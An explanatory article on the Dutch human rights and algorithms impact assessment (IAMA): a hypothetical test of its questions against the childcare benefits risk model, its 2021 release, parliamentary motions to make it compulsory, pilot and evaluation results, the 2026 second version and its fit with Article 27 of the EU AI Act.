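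The last steps are the test that courts commonly apply to restrictions on rights. In their endnotes, the authors cite the 2018 study for the clusters of rights and say they based the three grades loosely on work by Gerards from 2002 and 2018 and a 2020 article by Janssen. Most of this scholarship is older than the public debate about the benefits model, and the authors never mention the childcare benefits scandal in the text. The "human measure" suggests that they may still have had it in mind, as does their one completed example of the roadmap, a predictive algorithm for combating social security fraud, which they call completely fictitious.

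### A benefits model put through the questions

The following is a hypothetical example of how the benefits department might have used the IAMA's questions to decide whether to keep the risk classification model as it worked in May 2018, three years before the IAMA existed.

In Part 1, the department could have said that it needed the model because it had to pay within eight weeks and could not check every application first. A candid team might have noticed that the problem lay partly in the payment system, which the model did not change. Stating the objectives would have been more awkward, because the department's director said the model was meant to spare parents large repayments, but the tax authority also had to show that its fraud detection paid for itself. If the team had written down only the first objective, it would have judged the model in every later part as a service to parents.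 The legal basis could have been the first warning sign. A strict legal adviser would have asked which law explicitly allowed the algorithm, while a more accommodating one might have accepted the department's general task of checking applications as enough.

The nationality indicator would have been hard to defend in Part 2. The authors write that data must be the right proxy for what the organisation wants to identify. The benefit depended on lawful residence, but the model used nationality. The team would also have had to justify the indicator's weight, and while looking for evidence it might have discovered, months before the department did, that nationality no longer helped to predict errors. The model was self-learning by the authors' definition because it found its patterns in data, so the team would also have had to examine the old applications it learned from. If officials had checked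 foreign parents more often in the past, they would have found more of those parents' mistakes.

Part 3 includes a question about how staff can decide responsibly on the basis of the output. A truthful answer would have been that handlers could not see why the model had selected a file. When describing the effects on citizens, the team could truthfully have written that a high score only led an employee to look at the application. But to show the harm that made the affair a scandal, it would also have had to describe the letter asking the parent for evidence, the fraud label and the demand for tens of thousands of euros.

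In Part 4, the team would have left data protection to the DPIA and turned to discrimination. The authors list nationality as a protected ground, so a lawyer who saw direct discrimination would have looked for an exception in the legislation and, if there was none, stopped at step 2. That finding would have been open to dispute, since the authors note that equal treatment law covers social protection only in some cases, and the government later maintained that taking Dutch citizenship into account was not the same as using nationality as a risk factor.

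A team that accepted such arguments would have gone on to step 3, where red is the obvious grade. Step 6 should then have been decisive, because the department could have removed the indicator or recorded lawful residence instead. The Data Protection Authority later found that less intrusive processing would have been enough. In a fictitious example, the algorithm leads officials to check certain groups for fraud more quickly. The authors grade this red and conclude at step 7 that the algorithm's benefits do not outweigh the stigma, even with safeguards.

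### Whether it could prevent another scandal

Utrecht University says that the IAMA "can help prevent situations such as the 'toeslagenaffaire'". This claim is reasonable as far as the model used in that affair is concerned, provided that the team carrying out the assessment is competent and honest.

The claim is much weaker for the scandal as a whole. The tax authority's fraud team found people by searching databases after a tip, and probably no one would have thought of those searches as an algorithm that needed an assessment. The all-or-nothing recovery of debts was a matter of law and policy. The people discussing Part 3 could have raised it, but they had no power to change it. At most, they could have refused to let the model send parents into that system, or warned the people who could change it.

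The IAMA also depends on candid answers. In 2017 the tax authority gave the Data Protection Authority a partly wrong reply about its use of nationality. An organisation that misinforms its regulator can also misinform itself in a voluntary questionnaire. But if the reply came from ignorance, the IAMA might have helped, because its authors want the developer and the data scientist in the same discussion as the lawyer.

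Managers could also have ignored the result. The client who wants the algorithm is responsible for the assessment, no outsider has to approve it, and the authors invite management only to the discussion of public values in Part 1. Blijden, Smeets and van der Reijt (2026) evaluated ten completed IAMAs and found many incomplete or irrelevant answers in six. Within Part 4, organisations most often fell short on necessity, usually because they had not looked into alternatives or safeguards. Some also told the evaluators that it was unclear how the results should be used in decisions.

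The surviving records of the benefits model's nationality indicator begin only in March 2016. Even if ignored, a completed IAMA would have recorded who defended the indicator, when and on what grounds. The authors do not require organisations to publish their answers, however, so parents might never have seen them.

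## The 2021 release and what followed

### When the IAMA appeared

The first version of the IAMA almost certainly came out in the second half of 2021, but the dates given for it fall in different months. The URL of the government's Dutch web page contains the date 25 February 2021. The IAMA cannot have been published that day, because on 3 June Knops told the Tweede Kamer that the ministry would publish it "soon", and a week later ministers still expected it at the end of June. A February release would also have given the authors only a month to consult the Court of Audit's framework.

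Slides from the Council of Europe (2024) link to the government's English page, whose web address contains the date 31 July 2021. This may be the date of the Dutch original, and it fits the ministers' forecast if the work ran a month late. It cannot be the date of the English text, because the ministry dated its translation March 2022 and the government announced it on 17 May in Digital Government's *Dutch Impact Assessment for Algorithms available in English* (2022).

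Other evidence points to the autumn. A note to the Senate from October 2021 describes the assessment as still in preparation. Utrecht University's undated announcement quotes a report published on 21 October, and Schäfer (2021), in *Impact Assessment Mensenrechten & Algoritmen (IAMA)*, gives December as the date. By 26 November the interior minister had written that her ministry had developed the IAMA and that its use was voluntary, so it was presumably available to officials by then.

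None of these sources explains the mismatch. The ministry may have finished the document in July and publicised it only in the autumn. That would account for most of the dates, but it is a guess. Citing the year alone is safest.

### Calls for an obligation

Early comment on the IAMA was largely about whether public bodies should have to use it. In the October note, *Noodzakelijke informatie om risico's, baten en effectiviteit van AI-systemen te beoordelen*, Heleen Janssen, a researcher at the universities of Amsterdam and Cambridge, urged senators to press for a compulsory assessment that officials would carry out together with the DPIA. She also wanted some duty to publish the results, on the principle of "public, unless", and said that when a ministry bought a system from a company, the contract should require an assessment too.

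Janssen described four steps: identify the rights at stake, estimate the risks, judge proportionality and take measures. These steps are closer to those of a DPIA than to the four parts of the published IAMA, so she may have been working from an earlier plan. Tying the assessment to the DPIA would have saved officials time, but if the DPIA were the only trigger, the assessment would have missed algorithms that use no personal data.

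Amnesty International published *Xenophobic Machines* on 21 October. Utrecht University's announcement of the IAMA quoted Amnesty's criticism that the government's measures were inadequate because officials did not have to map human rights risks in advance, supervision was insufficient and agencies could keep their algorithms secret. The IAMA did not meet these objections because it was a voluntary questionnaire.

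Amnesty again asked for a binding human rights test. Its 2019 proposal had also covered companies, while this one was for the public sector, including law enforcement. Public bodies would carry out the test during design, development, use and evaluation, and would have to involve independent human rights experts, supervisors and people from the communities at risk. The IAMA already addressed many of the same issues, but an organisation could complete its fundamental rights check without inviting anyone from outside.

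In a debate on 24 November, the D66 MP Van Ginneken asked whether the government should not already be carrying out a compulsory human rights test. Ollongren replied two days later, in the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties' *Brief van de Minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2021). She was sympathetic but said that the IAMA would remain voluntary for the time being and that experience with it would help shape future law. She did not want new instruments while the government was still working out how the existing ones fitted together. She also pointed out that the DPIA covers discrimination as well as privacy, which is close to what Knops had argued in 2019.

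Ollongren promised that the government would respond to Amnesty soon, but the response took more than seven months. Alexandra van Huffelen, by then State Secretary, sent it on 4 July 2022 (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*, 2022). She agreed that public bodies must test algorithmic decision systems for their effect on human rights. She listed existing and upcoming tests, including the DPIA and the risk analysis in the proposed EU regulation on AI, and admitted that some were unfinished or too little used. She neither accepted nor rejected a binding test, and said she would report that summer on how the instruments worked together.

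Amnesty had also asked for compensation for parents whom the benefits model had selected partly because of their nationality. Van Huffelen wrote that the government was still considering this. Officials had used the model's risk scores for more than choosing applications to check. An external investigation would try to find out who had received the scores and what the consequences were.

Van Huffelen opened her letter with the childcare benefits scandal and the measures the government had announced after the parliamentary inquiry. She mentioned the IAMA later, as one of several tools for applying existing law, and did not include it among those measures.

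### What the House asked for in 2022

On 29 March 2022, House members Bouchallikh and Dekker-Abdulaziz (2022), in *Motie van de leden Bouchallikh en Dekker-Abdulaziz*, asked the government to make the assessment compulsory before anyone used an algorithm to evaluate people or make decisions about them, and to require publication where possible. They did not limit the request to public bodies, advanced systems or high risks. The only reason they gave was that an obligation could help prevent the misuse of algorithms.

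The House adopted the motion on 5 April. All four governing parties (VVD, D66, CDA and ChristenUnie) voted for it, as did most of the opposition. The SGP, JA21, PVV and FVD voted against, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Stemmingen moties Digitale overheid, datagebruik en algoritmen, digitale identiteit* (2022).

This vote did not make the IAMA compulsory, because a motion is only a request to the government. People often say that it did, probably partly because of headlines such as PONT Data&Privacy's *Lower House approves mandatory use of Human Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment* (2022), which appeared three days after the vote above a text from Utrecht University. The headline is defensible as a description of what the House wanted, but a hurried reader will think the assessment was already mandatory.

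Van Huffelen promised to investigate whether the IAMA could become compulsory. In her July letter, she wrote that a compulsory register of algorithms, which had also been requested, would need a law and would have to fit with the coming EU regulation. The same presumably applied to a compulsory IAMA.

Central government then agreed, also in 2022, to map the human rights impact of new high-risk AI systems. Ministries could use the IAMA or a comparable instrument. The agreement was much narrower than the motion, since it left out municipalities, existing systems and all algorithms below the high-risk threshold.

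A year later, Dekker-Abdulaziz (2023) proposed another motion. She noted that government bodies still made little use of the IAMA, and asked for a compulsory assessment of all new high-risk algorithms in central government, together with an entry in the public register. The House also adopted this motion, by a large majority. The trade magazine Computable reported the vote as if the government now had to comply. The need for a second motion suggests that the first had not created a duty. Van Huffelen also promised the Senate in 2023 that human rights tests of AI would be carried out, repeated and published.

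### The legal position in 2026

The IAMA is still voluntary. In its 2026 *Bijlage bij Kamerbrief beleidsreactie onderzoek geautomatiseerde risicoselectie*, the Ministerie van BZK described the DPIA as compulsory for automated risk selection that uses personal data, but wrote only that it would draw public bodies' attention to the importance of an impact assessment. It also mentioned other assessments, such as one from the infrastructure ministry.

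Article 27 of the EU AI Act will require public bodies and private providers of public services to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they start using certain high-risk AI systems. Blijden and colleagues gave August 2026 as the starting date, but the EU has since postponed it. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that the duties for high-risk systems would now start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. The Act prescribes what the assessment must contain, but organisations can produce it with or without the IAMA.

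### The pilots of 2023 and 2024

While the legal question remained open, the ministry paid for a trial of the IAMA. From autumn 2023 to spring 2024, Data School and the Rijks ICT Gilde, a group of government IT specialists, guided public bodies through it for 15 algorithms, some already in use and others in development or planned. Digital Government's *FRAIA Useful Tool for Human Rights Conversation* (2024) counts 15 organisations, while Utrecht University (2024) mentions "a range of government bodies" and 15 algorithms, so some bodies may have tested more than one.

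Straatman, Muis and colleagues published the results in June 2024 in the report *FRAIA in action*. According to Blijden and colleagues' summary, participants began sceptical but were always pleasantly surprised. They found that the IAMA started a conversation and helped them learn from colleagues in other fields. However, they struggled to find a time when everyone could attend. They also wanted fewer questions, found some of them ambiguous, and often did not know when an answer was good enough.

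The pilot report made seven recommendations, including in-person sessions led by a facilitator and a short preliminary scan to establish whether an algorithm needs an IAMA.

The enthusiasm should be discounted somewhat because Muis had co-written the IAMA, her group helped run the trial, and the participants had guidance that an ordinary municipality might not get. The complaints are more convincing because researchers with ties to the IAMA had little incentive to exaggerate them.

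### Ten completed assessments

The ministry hired an outside consultancy, Hooghiemstra & Partners, for the later evaluation. It invited dozens of organisations to take part. Five responded and supplied ten completed IAMAs and six privacy assessments. The algorithms ranged from simple decision trees to generative AI.

Blijden and colleagues rated the answers to all 57 questions in each IAMA, 570 answers in total. They called an answer complete if it addressed every element of the question and gave reasons, sufficient if it was relevant but brief, and incomplete if it was missing, partial or irrelevant. They put answers that they could not read, or that did not apply, in a fourth category. They also interviewed the organisations.

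| Part of the IAMA | Complete | Sufficient | Incomplete | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Why? | 54% | 14% | 27% | 5% |
| 2. What? | 37% | 18% | 39% | 7% |
| 3. How? | 57% | 19% | 18% | 6% |
| 4. Fundamental rights | 46% | 11% | 35% | 7% |

(Some rows do not add up to 100 because of rounding.)

These figures describe ten documents and cannot be generalised. The organisations volunteered, and the evaluators suspected that those confident in their work were more likely to do so. If so, the average IAMA is worse than these. The evaluators also could not check whether an answer was true, only whether it addressed the question and was consistent with the rest of the document.

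Some of the gaps were in areas where the benefits department had also failed. In four of the ten IAMAs, the team gave an incomplete answer on the legal basis, either naming no provision or not explaining why a general one was enough. Teams understood "bias" differently, and many answered questions about it by describing the quality of their data. When asked about effects on citizens, teams often described effects on their own organisation.

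The organisations found Part 4 the hardest. Most had no human rights lawyer, and only one could afford to hire a specialist. The mixed discussion group had worked fairly well in the earlier parts but was less useful here, because people argued from their own positions and sometimes moved quickly to the rights that the algorithm would benefit. The privacy assessments were consistently better, even when the same organisation had filled in its IAMA hastily. Public bodies had evidently learned to reason about data protection from years of compulsory DPIAs, but had no comparable practice with other rights.

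Most organisations thought the IAMA suited algorithms still in development better than those already in use, and compared assessing the latter to overdue maintenance. But even during development, the discussion in Part 1 of why an algorithm was needed could come too late, because the organisation had already chosen one. The whole process took from a week to a year and a half.

Still, every organisation said the IAMA had started a discussion about ethics that had hardly taken place before. The evaluators concluded that the conversation could be useful even if the resulting document was poor. That is plausible, and the conversation benefits the officials who take part, but a citizen who later wants to know why the government used an algorithm has only the document. Blijden and colleagues recommended a shorter IAMA with more emphasis on Part 4, a preliminary scan and guidance for particular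 fields such as fraud.

### Version 2

The second version appeared in February 2026, just before the final evaluation report, so the evaluators could not take it into account. Gerards, Muis and Vankan remained as authors, but Schäfer did not. Julia Straatman, who had worked on the pilots, and Max Boiten joined them.

The IAMA is now split into a 52-page questionnaire and a separate guide, *Toelichtingsdocument Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes* by Gerards, Muis and colleagues (2026), which contains most of the explanation. They describe the result as streamlined, but the four original parts now contain 68 numbered questions instead of 57. Teams can skip some of these because there are separate questions for self-learning algorithms and for those with rules written by people, and because nine questions in Part 4 apply only if existing law and case law have not settled whether the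 interference with a right is justified. A team that can skip those nine still has at least 55 to answer.

Gerards and colleagues now recommend a group of four to seven people, meeting in several sessions under a discussion leader. The core members are a project leader, a data scientist and a lawyer. They also recommend that at least two people understand the technology well enough to question it, so that the group does not depend on one expert. Representatives of the people affected can join the sessions or contribute separately. New questions cover whether those people have a say and can opt out, and how they can report a problem.

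A new Part 5 contains the final weighing of interests, which used to be the last step of the fundamental rights roadmap. The team lists the interests that the algorithm serves and those that it harms, then advises whether to use it and on what conditions. A responsible politician or official decides, and must explicitly accept or reject any remaining risks. This helps with the earlier confusion about what to do with the results. But the team now weighs rights alongside cost savings and efficiency. The revised IAMA acknowledges that nobody can compare such different interests in a fully rational way, and a manager under pressure to cut costs may find it easier to put savings first.

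In the guide, Gerards and colleagues no longer require a legal basis that explicitly allows the algorithm, only a clear one for the task or process in which the organisation uses it. This requirement is easier to apply but also more lenient, and the benefits department could probably have met it by pointing to its duty to assess benefits.

The other, stricter change requires teams to consider all problems surrounding the algorithm, including those that existed before it and that it did not cause. The all-or-nothing recovery of debts was such a problem, and under version 2 a team could not have dismissed it as a policy matter.

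### The link to the AI Act

The authors also adapted the IAMA to Article 27. Under that article an organisation has to describe:

- the process in which it will use the system
- how long and how often it will use it
- which groups of people the system is likely to affect
- the specific risks of harm to them
- how people will oversee the system
- what the organisation will do if the risks materialise, including how it will handle complaints

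An icon in the questionnaire marks the questions that correspond to these requirements. Organisations do not have to redo assessments they completed with the first version.

Dialogic, which worked on the new version with the university, says that public bodies can use it to meet the EU obligation. That is likely but not yet certain. When the ministry wrote about the new version, the EU's AI Office was still developing a template, which the ministry expected in mid-2026. The ministry plans an online form that combines the IAMA with the DPIA and, where possible, the EU template, so that officials do not have to answer the same questions repeatedly.

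The IAMA remains broader than the EU duty because it is also meant for algorithms outside the AI Act that have direct legal consequences for people or influence how the government categorises them. The benefits model learned from examples and affected access to a public benefit, so it would probably have come under Article 27. A list of risk indicators that officials had written by hand might not count as AI under the Act, even if it included nationality. The public body could then still decide whether to do an IAMA.
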